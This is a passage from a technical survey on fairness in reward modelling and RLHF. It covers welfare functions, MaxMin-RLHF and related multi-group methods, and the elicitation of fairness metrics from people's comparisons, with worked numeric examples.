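The even margins fit the preferences better and are fairer by the paper's measure, so they should have the lower loss. They do with the additive form, but the multiplicative form gives the uneven margins a lower loss. Dividing by F^γ would correct this. In the experiments, however, models trained with the multiplicative form produced more even rewards, so the code may differ from the printed equation.

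### Results of the resource-allocation method

Neither version reduced the reward models' accuracy much. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the ordinary model scored 78.1%, the additive version 78.4% and the multiplicative version 77.5%. On HH-RLHF, all three scored between 73.5% and 74.0%. When the reward models picked the best of up to 64 samples from a language model, both fairness versions selected better responses than the ordinary one.

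The paper also applies the idea to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) as an implicit reward, and the fairness term acts on margins in this reward. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to judge how often a policy's answers beat a reference model's, and its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. For a policy based on LLaMA 3, this win rate rose from 16.7% with plain DPO to 20.5% with the additive term and 21.1% with the multiplicative term. For a policy based on Qwen2.5, it rose from 18.9% to 21.1% with the additive term and 19.7% with the multiplicative term.

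These are gains in general quality, and part of them may come from shorter answers. A DPO variant that penalizes only length reached 20.9% and 20.0% on the same two models, about as good as the fairness terms. The choice of τ made little difference, with LLaMA 3 win rates between 19.7% and 20.5% across five values from −5 to 10. Increasing α improved quality up to about 0.1 and reduced it beyond that.

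Requiring even margins is in one respect stricter than requiring FARO's parity. If every comparison had the same margin, every group would have the same average preference probability, whatever labels the designer chose. Parity can hold even when margins are uneven. For example, if each of two groups has one comparison with a margin of 2 and another with a margin of 0.5, parity holds exactly, but F is 2.9 out of 4.

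The paper's only evidence on social groups comes from CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotyped than the other. The ordinary reward model tended to score the more stereotyped sentences higher, and the difference was smaller with either fairness term. The paper plots the scores but doesn't quantify the reduction, and it calls this a simple validation.

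## Fairness written as a welfare function over people or groups

A reward model can satisfy a constraint on the gap between groups by getting worse for the better-served group. A welfare function, which combines everyone's benefits into one number to maximize, does not increase when this happens. The benefits usually come from reward models trained on comparisons, while the designer chooses in advance how to combine them.

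### From the sum to the minimum

Suppose a developer can release one of three chatbots to two groups of users. The benefits to group 1 and group 2 are (9, 3), (6, 5) or (5.5, 5.2). Four welfare functions are common:

- The utilitarian sum adds the benefits: u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ.
- The Nash product multiplies them: u₁ · u₂ · … · uₙ. It requires positive benefits.
- The egalitarian minimum is the benefit of whoever is worst off: min(u₁, …, uₙ).
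- The generalized Gini function sorts the benefits from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the most weight: w₁ · (lowest) + w₂ · (second lowest) + …, with w₁ > w₂ > … > 0.

| Benefits | Sum | Nash product | Gini, weights 1 and 0.5 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 3) | **12** | 27 | 7.5 | 3 |
| (6, 5) | 11 | **30** | **8** | 5 |
| (5.5, 5.2) | 10.7 | 28.6 | 7.95 | **5.2** |

The sum is highest for the chatbot that is excellent for group 1 and poor for group 2. The Nash product and the Gini function are highest for (6, 5). The minimum is highest for (5.5, 5.2), which gives 0.5 less to group 1 and 0.2 more to group 2 than (6, 5) does.

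A single family contains the sum, the product and the minimum. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, write it as

W(u) = [(1/n) · Σ uᵢ^m]^(1/m), with m ≤ 1

At m = 1 this is the average, which ranks options in the same order as the sum. As m approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks them like the Nash product, and as m falls towards minus infinity it becomes the minimum. In the example, the best option is (9, 3) when m is above about 0.36, (6, 5) when m is between about 0.36 and about −6.8, and (5.5, 5.2) when m is lower. The Gini function has a similar parameter, the weight on the better-off group when the worse-off group has a weight of 1. The best option is (9, 3) when this weight is above 0.67, (6, 5) when it is between 0.67 and 0.4, and (5.5, 5.2) when it is below 0.4. With either function, a designer has to set the parameter by hand or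 learn it, for instance from votes.

### Efficiency, impartiality and transfers

Siddique, Sinha and Cao (2023), in *Fairness in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, require a fair welfare function to have three properties. Efficiency means that welfare rises whenever somebody gains and nobody loses. Impartiality means that swapping two people's benefits leaves welfare unchanged, so (9, 3) and (3, 9) are equally good. The transfer principle (or Pigou-Dalton principle) means that welfare rises when some benefit moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one without reversing who is ahead.

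Moving one unit from group 1 to group 2 turns (9, 3) into (8, 4). This raises the Nash product from 27 to 32 and the Gini score from 7.5 to 8 but leaves the sum at 12, so the sum violates the transfer principle. The minimum violates efficiency because it stays at 3 when (9, 3) improves to (10, 3). The Nash product and the Gini function satisfy all three properties.

These properties do not settle most real choices. In a change from (9, 3) to (6, 5), group 1 loses 3 and group 2 gains only 2, so the change is not a pure transfer. Whether it is worth making depends on the weights.

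A weighted sum with a fixed weight for each group breaks impartiality. In the example, weights of 1 for group 1 and 2 for group 2 give (6, 5) the top score of 16. If the groups' positions are reversed, the same weights give (3, 9) a score of 21 and (5, 6) only 17, so the less equal option scores higher. Gini weights avoid this because the larger weight always goes to whichever group is worse off. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) also point out in *FairDICE* that a linear weighted sum can't capture Nash or max-min fairness.

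In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved that the sum is the only welfare function that satisfies three assumptions: individuals and society both follow the standard axioms for choice under risk, society treats everyone alike, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites this theorem as a reason to add up users' rewards in RLHF.

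An egalitarian has to reject one of the axioms, and a coin toss shows which. Suppose one policy gives group 1 a benefit of 1 and group 2 nothing, and another does the reverse. The axioms imply that a society indifferent between the two policies must also be indifferent between either policy and a coin toss to choose one. Many people would call the coin toss fairer, and it raises the minimum of the two groups' expected benefits from 0 to 0.5.

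### A reward for each user, learned through a Gini function

Siddique and colleagues built a welfare function into the reward model itself. Their method, fairness-induced preference-based reinforcement learning (FPbRL), is for systems that act over time, such as traffic lights. Annotators compare short segments of behaviour instead of texts. For each step of a segment, the reward model outputs a separate number for each user or objective. The method adds these up over the segment, applies the Gini function G to the totals, and puts the result into the Bradley-Terry model:

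P(segment a preferred to segment b) = σ(G(Rₐ) − G(R_b))

Here Rₐ and R_b are the lists of totals. If the totals are (6, 5) for one segment and (9, 3) for another, the Gini scores are 8 and 7.5, and the predicted chance that the annotator prefers (6, 5) is 62%. Training adjusts the separate rewards until these predictions fit the comparisons. The policy then maximizes the Gini function of its expected rewards. In each update, the user currently worst off gets a weight of 1, the next 0.5, the next 0.25, and so on.

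Comparisons may not contain enough information to recover separate rewards. For a single step, benefits of (9, 3) and (5, 5) both have a Gini score of 7.5, so no comparison can tell them apart. Comparing longer segments can. Without discounting, a step worth (9, 3) followed by one worth (3, 9) totals (12, 12), which scores 18, while two steps of (5, 5) score only 15. If the welfare function is impartial, comparisons can never show which reward belongs to which user, so a designer shouldn't read the learned numbers as measurements of how much each person benefits.

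The 2023 experiments compared FPbRL with ordinary reinforcement learning and with standard preference-based learning in three simulated environments:

- In species conservation, the policy manages sea otters and the abalones they eat, both endangered. The objectives are the two population densities.
- In resource gathering, it collects gold, gems and stones on a 5-by-5 grid. Stones are more plentiful but worth only 0.4, against 1 for gold or a gem.
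- In traffic control, it runs the lights at an eight-lane intersection. The objectives are the waiting times on the four sides of the road.

FPbRL had the highest Gini score in all three, which is unsurprising because neither competing method was designed to maximize it. Better evidence is that FPbRL also had the least variation between objectives and the best result for the worst-off objective. In traffic control, these more even results came with a slightly longer total waiting time, because the policy gave more priority to roads with fewer cars.

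The preferences in the 2023 paper were synthetic rather than collected from people. The paper describes the welfare function as determining them, so the reward model's assumption about its annotators was apparently correct by construction. The journal version, *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Sinha and Cao, 2026), also uses synthetic teachers but makes them less ideal, with short-sighted choices, deviations and perturbed feedback. It reports that the policies remain efficient and impartial. Whether real people compare outcomes as a Gini function does is still an open question, and synthetic labels are an uncertain guide to it. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues) compared synthetic labels with labels from a crowd on three simulated movement tasks and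 found the synthetic ones a good proxy only under some circumstances.

FPbRL also needs its weights before training starts. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) instead learns a set of fair policies for different preferences. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis) keeps the policies that no other policy Lorenz-dominates, a test that doesn't require exact weights. One option Lorenz-dominates another if its running totals, counted from the worst-off upwards, are at least as high at every step and higher at one or more. The running totals for the three chatbots are (3, 12), (5, 11) and (5.2, 10.7). None dominates another, so the test would keep all three.

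### Why one reward can't represent groups that disagree

For language models, the groups are usually annotators with different preferences. If a developer pools their comparisons, training combines the preferences by a rule no one chose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this an implicit aggregation rule. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) cites earlier work that identifies the rule as the Borda count, a voting method that in effect scores each option by how often it beats the others.

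Suppose 80% of annotators belong to group 1, whose members prefer response X to response Y 90% of the time, and 20% belong to group 2, whose members prefer X only 10% of the time. Overall, annotators choose X in 74% of comparisons. The pooled reward model therefore scores X 1.05 points higher than Y, while group 2's own comparisons imply a score 2.20 points lower. More data from the same annotators would only make the 74% estimate more precise.

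Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turn this into a theorem. It gives a lower bound on how much reward a group loses under the pooled policy, compared with a policy trained for that group alone:

loss ≥ c · ε · (1 − η) / β²

Here η is the group's share of the data, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, β is the weight of the KL penalty, and c combines constants that depend on the model. The loss is therefore larger for small groups with unusual preferences. The printed bound looks slightly too strong, because the proof sketch squares the error in the reward. This supports a bound with ε²(1 − η)², which is weaker when the groups differ only a little.

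Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for single-reward RLHF. But the benchmark is each group's own favourite policy, so when groups disagree, any shared policy will fall short for at least one of them. Using several rewards lets the designer choose which groups fall short.

In an example from Zhong and colleagues, half the population values options A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Every option wins half of the pooled comparisons, so the pooled data don't show that B is the compromise. With a separate reward for each group, the Nash product is 0.25 for B and 0 for the others, and the minimum is 0.5 for B and 0 for the others. The sum is 1 for all three, so separate rewards wouldn't help a utilitarian choose between them.

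### How MaxMin-RLHF works

MaxMin-RLHF learns a reward model for each group of annotators without group labels. The designer must choose the number of groups and know which comparisons came from the same annotator. The algorithm, a form of expectation-maximization, assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, then retrains each model on its assigned annotators' comparisons. It repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

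Policy training follows the minimum:

maximize over π: min over groups u of E[rᵤ(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

At each step, the algorithm calculates every group's average reward under the current policy, finds the lowest, and updates the policy to raise it. Once another group has the lowest average, the updates switch to that group.

The minimum applies to averages over many responses, so a coin toss can score as well as a compromise. In the A, B and C example, a policy that always answers B gives both groups 0.5, and so does one that answers A half the time and C the other half. Under MaxMin-RLHF, the compromise scores higher only if its KL penalty is smaller. Zhong and colleagues avoid the issue by analysing only deterministic policies.

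Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin-RLHF with GPT-2 on film reviews. Of the simulated users, 80% wanted positive text and 20% wanted short text. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy test because the two preferences hardly conflict.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating annotators from pairs of groups with opposed preferences. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. At a ratio of 10 to 1, it predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices and 42.0% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. The clustering algorithm assigned every annotator to the correct group after four rounds.

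GPT-4 also judged how often the trained policies beat the original Tulu2-7B. In the table, group A is the majority whenever the sizes differ.

| Win rate (%) | Pair 1, A | Pair 1, B | Pair 2, A | Pair 2, B | Pair 3, A | Pair 3, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Single reward, groups equal | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Single reward, 10 to 1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

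MaxMin-RLHF beats the 10-to-1 policies by 10 to 15 points for group B, without doing worse for group A. However, the set-up describes its reward models as trained on equal-sized groups. If so, it should be compared with the middle row, where its advantage is 1 to 8 points. With only 50 evaluation prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The table is clear evidence that training on a single reward serves a small minority poorly, but much weaker evidence that maximizing the minimum would fix this.

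### Small minorities and later methods

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that MaxMin-RLHF gets worse for the minority as the minority shrinks. A reward model trained on 1% of the data is inaccurate, so maximizing its reward does little to help the group it represents. In their film-review experiment, the minority had to make up about 20% of annotators before its results came near the majority's.

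Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, assumes that groups weigh a common set of features differently. It learns the features from all groups' comparisons and each group's weights from its own comparisons. The table gives the minority's average score on film reviews written by GPT-2 and on school maths problems (the GSM8K dataset) solved by Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. A policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.81 on reviews and about 0.41 on maths.

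| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing features helped most where data were scarce, and in maths MaxMin-RLHF did better once the minority reached 15%. Both tasks suit SharedRep-RLHF because the simulated groups were designed to share a preference, for short reviews in one task and correct answers in the other.

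Mukherjee and colleagues state an error bound for SharedRep-RLHF that shrinks with the total number of comparisons, for every group however small. That can't be right for a group that supplied no comparisons, since there would be no data from which to estimate its weights. Zhong and colleagues prove a more believable bound for a similar model. Pooling makes the shared features easier to learn, but each party still has to supply enough comparisons to estimate its own weights.

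Zhong and colleagues use these estimates to maximize the Nash product, judging each policy by the least favourable rewards consistent with the data. They prove that the resulting policy is approximately efficient and approximately satisfies the transfer principle. In a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, it lost less Nash welfare than policies from a pooled reward or from separately estimated rewards. The pooled reward did badly even when every party counted equally in training. Reweighting a minority's comparisons therefore works less well than keeping its reward separate, at least when preferences conflict as they did here.

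Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) report a less informative result in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*. They clustered 60 simulated raters by style and trained a reward model for each cluster. Accuracy rose from 46.9% with a single pooled model to 67.9%, and the gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points. But the pooled model did worse than a coin toss, and the three groups had 20 raters each, although the paper calls one the majority and the others minorities. They also trained no policy, so they never had to choose between the groups.

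Two methods address that choice. *MPO* (2025) combines policies already trained for different preferences, without a new round of reinforcement learning. It also shows that max-min training generalizes the weighted sum, because the minimum is the weighted sum under the least favourable weights. *Projection Optimization* (2025) lets groups disagree about the welfare function itself. Each group has a target set of acceptable outcomes, and the objective is either to reach the region where all the sets overlap or to minimize the weighted sum of squared distances from them.

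### Do rewards of different groups share a scale?

All of these methods compare or combine numbers from different reward models, and it is unclear what justifies this. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant or adding a constant leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, as *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) notes in warning against comparing rewards on different scales. The Bradley-Terry model fixes a unit but no zero, and the unit measures how consistently people choose. If one group's members choose X over Y 90% of the time and another's do so 60% of the time, the gaps in reward are 2.20 and 0.41. Members of the second group may care just as much but disagree among themselves.

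Both problems can change the decision. Multiplying group 2's benefits in the chatbot example by four gives the options (9, 12), (6, 20) and (5.5, 20.8). The sum is now highest for the last option instead of the first, and the minimum is highest for the first instead of the last. The Nash product is still highest for the middle option, but adding 10 to everyone's original benefits makes it highest for the first, at 19 · 13 = 247 against 240 and 235.6 for the other two.

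Zhong and colleagues state that, within the one-parameter family of welfare functions, only the Nash product is unaffected by the unit used to measure each party's reward, and only the sum is unaffected by where each party's zero is set. The minimum depends on both. Their method adds a fixed constant to every reward to keep it positive, and they acknowledge that a different constant may lead to a different policy.

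One reply is to measure each group's gain from a fallback, such as the starting model, and choose the option with the largest product of gains. This is the Nash bargaining solution. It doesn't depend on the unit or zero of each group's scale, but it does depend on the fallback. If the starting model gives the groups (5, 1), the gains under the three options are (4, 2), (1, 4) and (0.5, 4.2), and the first option, (9, 3), has the largest product. Group 2 remains far behind because the gains are measured from an unequal starting point.

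Another reply is to standardize the rewards before combining them. *Two is better than one* (2026) does this for two reward signals, not groups of people. When it combined the signals before standardizing, one dominated the training gradient by roughly a factor of ten. For groups, standardizing would stop one from dominating just because its rewards are on a larger scale, but it would give a group that barely cares as much influence as one that cares a great deal.

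Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, openly assume "for simplicity" that people's preferences are comparable. This is easier to defend than if their participants had only chosen between two responses, because they all rated statements on the same seven-point scale. Choices alone don't show how strongly people prefer a response, so a rule that uses only choices can pick an option that a majority slightly prefers and a minority hates. Dai and Fleisig suggest adapting distortion, a measure from voting theory, to quantify the resulting loss of welfare.

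### Should the worst-off group decide?

Maximizing the minimum ignores a group's size and how much others lose. It can also treat a group as disadvantaged when its preferences are merely noisy. Suppose one group prefers X 90% of the time, another prefers Y 60% of the time, and each group's less-preferred response has a reward of zero. If the policy answers X with probability p, the groups receive 2.20p and 0.41(1 − p). Ignoring the KL penalty, the minimum is highest when these are equal, at p = 0.16. The second group, which has hardly any collective preference, then receives its preferred response 84% of the time. It would never receive that response under the sum, and would receive it half the time under the Nash product.

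Mukherjee and colleagues similarly identify the worst-off group as the one whose own best policy is the most random, which tends to be the group whose rewards distinguish least between responses. This can hold only if the zero point of each group's rewards is fixed, because adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group is worst off without affecting how random that group's best policy is. They also find that identifying the worst-off group can take many comparisons. The number that guarantees success grows as the inverse fourth power of the difference between groups, so halving the difference multiplies that number by 16.

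Caution about uncertain rewards can make the problem worse. If a designer judges each group by the lowest reward consistent with its data, a group with few comparisons looks worse off because less is known about it. Groups may also have a reason to exaggerate. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Kleine Buening and colleagues showing that such methods need not be strategyproof, meaning that people can benefit from misreporting their preferences.

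Egalitarians have a good answer to the complaint about size, because the rule is meant to protect people whom a majority would outvote. The minimum is also hard to manipulate by redrawing groups. If the designer splits the first group above into two identical groups, the minimum is unchanged, but the probability of answering X that maximizes the Nash product rises from one half to two thirds. The complaint about noise is harder to answer. A Gini function limits how much weight the worst-off group gets, but with weights of 1 and 0.5, maximizing it in this example means always answering X, which gives the noisy group no protection.

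The best evidence from real people suggests that the choice of welfare function sometimes matters little. Bakker and colleagues recruited 3,211 people in the UK, mostly in groups of four or five, to write opinions on political questions. A language model drafted 16 possible consensus statements, a reward model predicted how much each person would agree with each one, and a welfare function used these predictions to select one. Participants preferred the selected statements to those of an ordinary prompted model more than 70% of the time. Switching between welfare functions made no reliable difference to average agreement or to the agreement of the least satisfied member. Welfare functions select different statements only when some options help one person at another's expense, and 16 drafts all meant to reach consensus may include few such options.

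## Learning a fairness measure from people's comparisons

People who can't say how much a gap between groups should count may still be able to say which of two systems they prefer. Metric elicitation uses these preferences to estimate the weights in a fairness formula. People compare two whole classifiers, or summaries of their errors, rather than two responses as in ordinary reward modelling. A designer can then use the estimated formula to rank systems or as a training reward.

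### The hidden measure

Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, assume that each person ranks classifiers by a cost that they could not write down themselves:

Ψ = (1 − λ) · Σᵢ aᵢ · rᵢ + λ · Σ over pairs of groups (u, v) of Σᵢ bᵢᵘᵛ · |rᵢᵘ − rᵢᵛ|

Here rᵢ is the overall rate of error type i, and rᵢᵘ is its rate in group u. A yes-or-no decision has two types of error, false negatives and false positives. The weights a set how much errors count, the weights b set how much gaps between groups count, and λ, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets the trade-off between the two. The overall scale doesn't affect anyone's ranking, so Hiranandani and colleagues fix it by convention, making the squares of the a weights add up to 1 and applying a similar rule to b.

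Suppose a person's hidden measure for two groups is

Ψ = 0.5 · (0.8 · FNR + 0.6 · FPR) + 0.5 · |FNR₁ − FNR₂|

where FNR and FPR are the false-negative and false-positive rates. This person considers a false negative somewhat worse than a false positive. The only gap they care about is the one in false-negative rates, so their idea of fairness is equal opportunity. The algorithm has to discover all this from comparisons.

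### How comparisons locate a direction

The search begins with classifiers that have the same error rates in both groups, so the gaps are zero and the person's choices depend only on 0.8 · FNR + 0.6 · FPR. The two weights define a direction in the plane of error rates, and the task is to find its angle, which is 36.9° in this example.

The questions come from a circle of classifiers centred on a coin toss, which has error rates of 50% and 50%. Starting from the centre, a step of fixed length lowers the cost most when it goes straight against the weights. The person's favourite point on the circle therefore reveals the ratio of the weights. With a radius of 0.2, five points on the relevant quarter of the circle are:

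| Angle | FNR | FPR | Hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 30.0% | 50.0% | 0.540 |
| 22.5° | 31.5% | 42.3% | 0.506 |
| 45° | 35.9% | 35.9% | 0.502 |
| 67.5° | 42.3% | 31.5% | 0.528 |
| 90° | 50.0% | 30.0% | 0.580 |

The algorithm is not given the last column. It uses only the fact that the cost falls to a single lowest point along the arc and then rises. The person compares each point with its neighbour, which takes four questions, and prefers 45° to both 22.5° and 67.5°. The favourite must therefore lie between those two angles, which narrows the interval from 90 degrees to 45. In the next round the person prefers 33.75° to both 22.5° and 45°, which leaves the interval from 22.5° to 45°. After seven rounds and 28 comparisons, the interval is 90/2⁷ = 0.7 degrees wide, and the ratio of the two weights, 1.33, is known to within about 0.03.

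With more than two types of error, the algorithm searches several angles one at a time, holding the others fixed, and goes through the whole set four times.

### From errors to gaps between groups

The absolute values in Ψ make the next step harder, because the effect of raising one group's error rate depends on which group has the higher rate. Hiranandani and colleagues avoid this by giving group 2 a classifier with extreme error rates, so that the sign of every gap is known in advance.

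Suppose each group contains half of the qualified people and half of the unqualified. If the classifier rejects everyone in group 2, that group's false-negative rate is 100% and its false-positive rate is 0%. The example measure becomes

Ψ = −0.30 · FNR₁ + 0.15 · FPR₁ + constant

If the classifier accepts everyone in group 2, it becomes

Ψ = 0.70 · FNR₁ + 0.15 · FPR₁ + constant

Both are linear, so the same circular search finds the ratios of their coefficients, −2 and 4.67. Writing cᵢ for λbᵢ / (1 − λ), and using the error weights from the first search, these ratios give two equations:

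(0.4 − c₁) / (0.3 + c₂) = −2 and (0.4 + c₁) / (0.3 − c₂) = 4.67

The solution is c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0, which correctly puts all the weight on the false-negative gap. The size of the solution also gives λ, since λ / (1 − λ) = 1 means λ = 0.5. However, the 2020 algorithm keeps only the relative sizes of the gap weights and finds λ with a separate search. In that search, group 2 is classified by coin toss and group 1 has error rates of at least 50%. For each candidate λ, the algorithm computes the classifier that would be best if that λ were correct, then asks the person to compare these classifiers.

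The estimated fairness weights depend on people's opinions of systems that reject everyone in one group, but few people have a considered opinion about such systems. The negative coefficient on FNR₁ also means that, when everyone in group 2 is rejected, this person prefers to reject more of the qualified members of group 1. Someone might care about gaps but refuse to close them by making anyone worse off. They would answer the questions about a rejected group 2 using 0.8 · FNR + 0.6 · FPR alone, and no weights in the formula would fit both sets of answers.

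### The number of questions and the effect of mistakes

The number of comparisons needed to learn the error weights grows as q · log(1/ε), where q is the number of types of error and ε is the precision. For the gap weights, this is multiplied by the number of pairs of groups, and for λ the number grows as log(1/ε). Doubling the precision therefore adds far fewer comparisons than adding groups or classes does. A classifier with five classes instead of two has 20 types of error instead of 2, and five groups form ten pairs instead of one. At a precision of 0.001, the formula that Hiranandani and colleagues give for their experiments implies about 550 comparisons for two classes and two groups, and about 68,000 for five of each.

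They assume that a person answers correctly whenever two costs differ by more than some threshold, and may give any answer when the difference is smaller. This threshold limits the precision of the result. Near the favourite point, an error of δ radians in the angle raises the cost by only about ρδ²/2, where ρ is the circle's radius. If a person can't detect cost differences below 0.001 and the radius is 0.2, the angle remains uncertain by about √(2 · 0.001 / 0.2) = 0.1 radians, or 6°. In the example, the ratio of the weights could then be anywhere from 1.1 to 1.7, however many questions the person answers. The paper's error bound contains the same square root.

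The Bradley-Terry model tolerates mistakes better than metric elicitation does, because it allows for them at any difference between the options and makes them rarer as the difference grows. In metric elicitation, one mistake on an easy question can eliminate the half of the interval that contains the right answer, and later questions in that search never return to it. A person who makes mistakes on 2% of questions has a 43% chance of making at least one in 28 questions, though not every mistake harms the result.

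A computer program gave all the answers in the 2020 experiments. For each combination of two to five classes and two to five groups, Hiranandani and colleagues generated 100 random measures and had the program answer according to each. The algorithm recovered weights close to the true ones. The estimated measures also ranked 100 real classifiers on each of four datasets almost exactly as the true measures did, while standard choices such as equal weights did worse. This is good evidence that the search works when its assumptions hold, but the experiments did not test whether people judge fairness by a formula of this form.

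### Squared gaps

In the linear measure, a gap of 10 percentage points costs twice as much as a gap of 5. Many people might consider it more than twice as bad. Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond*, therefore replace the absolute gaps with a quadratic function. For two groups and a yes-or-no decision, their fairness cost is

½ · (B₁₁ · d₁² + 2 · B₁₂ · d₁ · d₂ + B₂₂ · d₂²)

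where d₁ is the gap in true-positive rates and d₂ is the gap in true-negative rates. A gap of 10 points now costs four times as much as a gap of 5. The middle term lets one gap make the other better or worse, for example when the same group is behind on both.

The method works because a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance. The algorithm runs the linear search in small neighbourhoods around several points to find the direction of the slope at each, then works out the curve from how the slope changes between them. For a general quadratic measure with k classes, the number of comparisons grows as k² · log(1/ε). The 2022 paper proves that no method can do much better, since each answer provides at most one bit of information and there are about k² unknowns.

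The quadratic version is more sensitive to mistakes. In a smaller neighbourhood the curve is straighter, but the options are harder to tell apart. The error bound contains √(s + t/s), where s is the neighbourhood's radius and t is the smallest difference a person can detect. If t is 0.0001, this term is smallest at a radius of 0.01, where it is 0.14. The corresponding term for the linear search, with a radius of 0.2, is 0.02.

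The answers were again simulated rather than collected from people. At a precision of 0.01, the algorithm needed an average of 332 comparisons for two classes and two groups, 2,739 for two classes and five groups, and about 19,000 for five classes and five groups. At ten seconds per comparison, a person would take between 55 minutes and 53 hours. Hiranandani and colleagues recommend reducing the number of unknowns, for instance by giving similar classes the same weights. A designer can also avoid the questions by inferring weights from decisions people have already made.

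Both papers suggest collecting answers through A/B tests, in which a company deploys two classifiers and sees which one its users engage with more. But engagement is not a judgement about fairness. The linear method would also require the company to deploy classifiers that reject everyone in one group.

A quadratic estimate may add little over a linear one. The 2022 paper simulated a person with a quadratic measure, then used different estimates of that measure to rank real classifiers on two datasets. On a scale where 1 means the same order as the true measure gives and 0 means no relation, the quadratic estimate scored above 0.99 on both datasets and the linear estimate scored 0.96 and 0.97. Giving equal weight to all errors and gaps scored only 0.38 and 0.50. In this test, learning the weights improved the rankings far more than using the correct quadratic form did.

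### Can people compare tables of error rates?

The confusion matrix, a table that counts a classifier's right and wrong predictions of each kind, is the standard summary of its errors. Hiranandani's doctoral thesis, *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (2021), describes earlier work by Shen and colleagues on how lay people read these tables. In interviews and a survey of 102 people, participants struggled with both the terms and the layout. In another study of 483 people, a flow chart was the most popular of four redesigns, followed by a bar chart.

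Hiranandani used both charts in a study with ten participants, who all had some experience of machine learning or biomedical research. According to *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (2022), the flow chart helps people see which predictions went where, and the bar chart helps them see the quantities. Each question charted the results of two systems for diagnosing cancer, as numbers out of 100 patients, and participants chose the system they would prefer their doctor to use. After the search had estimated a participant's weights, 15 more comparisons with randomly chosen error counts tested whether the weights predicted the participant's choices.

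The answers here came from real people. The predictions matched 91% of a participant's choices on average, with a range of 73% to 100%, and more than 85% for nine of the ten participants. The estimated weights varied widely. A missed cancer was 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm under one participant's weights, and 31 times as bad under those of two others.

Hiranandani acknowledges that the study had no baseline, and simple baselines could have predicted most of the choices. The test pairs came from a disc around the coin-toss classifier. If they were spread evenly over it, two sets of weights whose directions differ by an angle Δ would agree on a share 1 − Δ/180° of the pairs. For a person who considers a missed cancer seven times as bad as a false alarm, as three participants apparently did, equal weights would predict 80% of choices. Always preferring fewer missed cancers would predict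 95%. The study therefore shows that people's choices were fairly consistent, but it is weak evidence that the search found their exact weights.

The interview participants agreed that comparing two systems was easier than saying how many times worse a missed cancer was than a false alarm, which none of them could do with full confidence. But they still found it difficult to weigh missed cancers against false alarms, and some had trouble when the numbers were close. They also took longer over close comparisons, which the search produces in its later rounds. In the seventh round of the earlier example, neighbouring options differ by about a tenth of a percentage point. Such options can look identical with numbers out of 100, so Hiranandani recommends showing results out of 10,000 or more.

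The study included no groups and no fairness term, so it tested only the first part of the search, on the easiest kind of question. A fairness question would contain twice as many numbers, often for a system that treats one group absurdly. None of these studies asked people such questions.

### Judging pairs of people instead

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020) observe in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* that people often can't explain what fairness is but can recognize unfairness in a specific case. They show each stakeholder two individuals, such as loan applicants, and offer four answers: treat the two alike, treat the first at least as well as the second, treat the second at least as well as the first, or no constraint. The answers don't need to fit any formula, and stakeholders may contradict one another.

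The algorithm never estimates a fairness measure. It trains the most accurate classifier it can find under the constraints:

minimize the error rate over D and α ≥ 0, subject to

P(yes for person i) − P(yes for person j) ≤ αᵢⱼ + γ, for every pair (i, j)

(1/N) · Σ wᵢⱼ · αᵢⱼ ≤ η

D is a randomized classifier, so each person has a probability of getting a yes. N is the number of pairs stakeholders were asked about, and wᵢⱼ is the share of stakeholders who want j treated at least as well as i. The designer chooses γ, a difference in probability that is always acceptable, and η, a limit on the average excess over γ.

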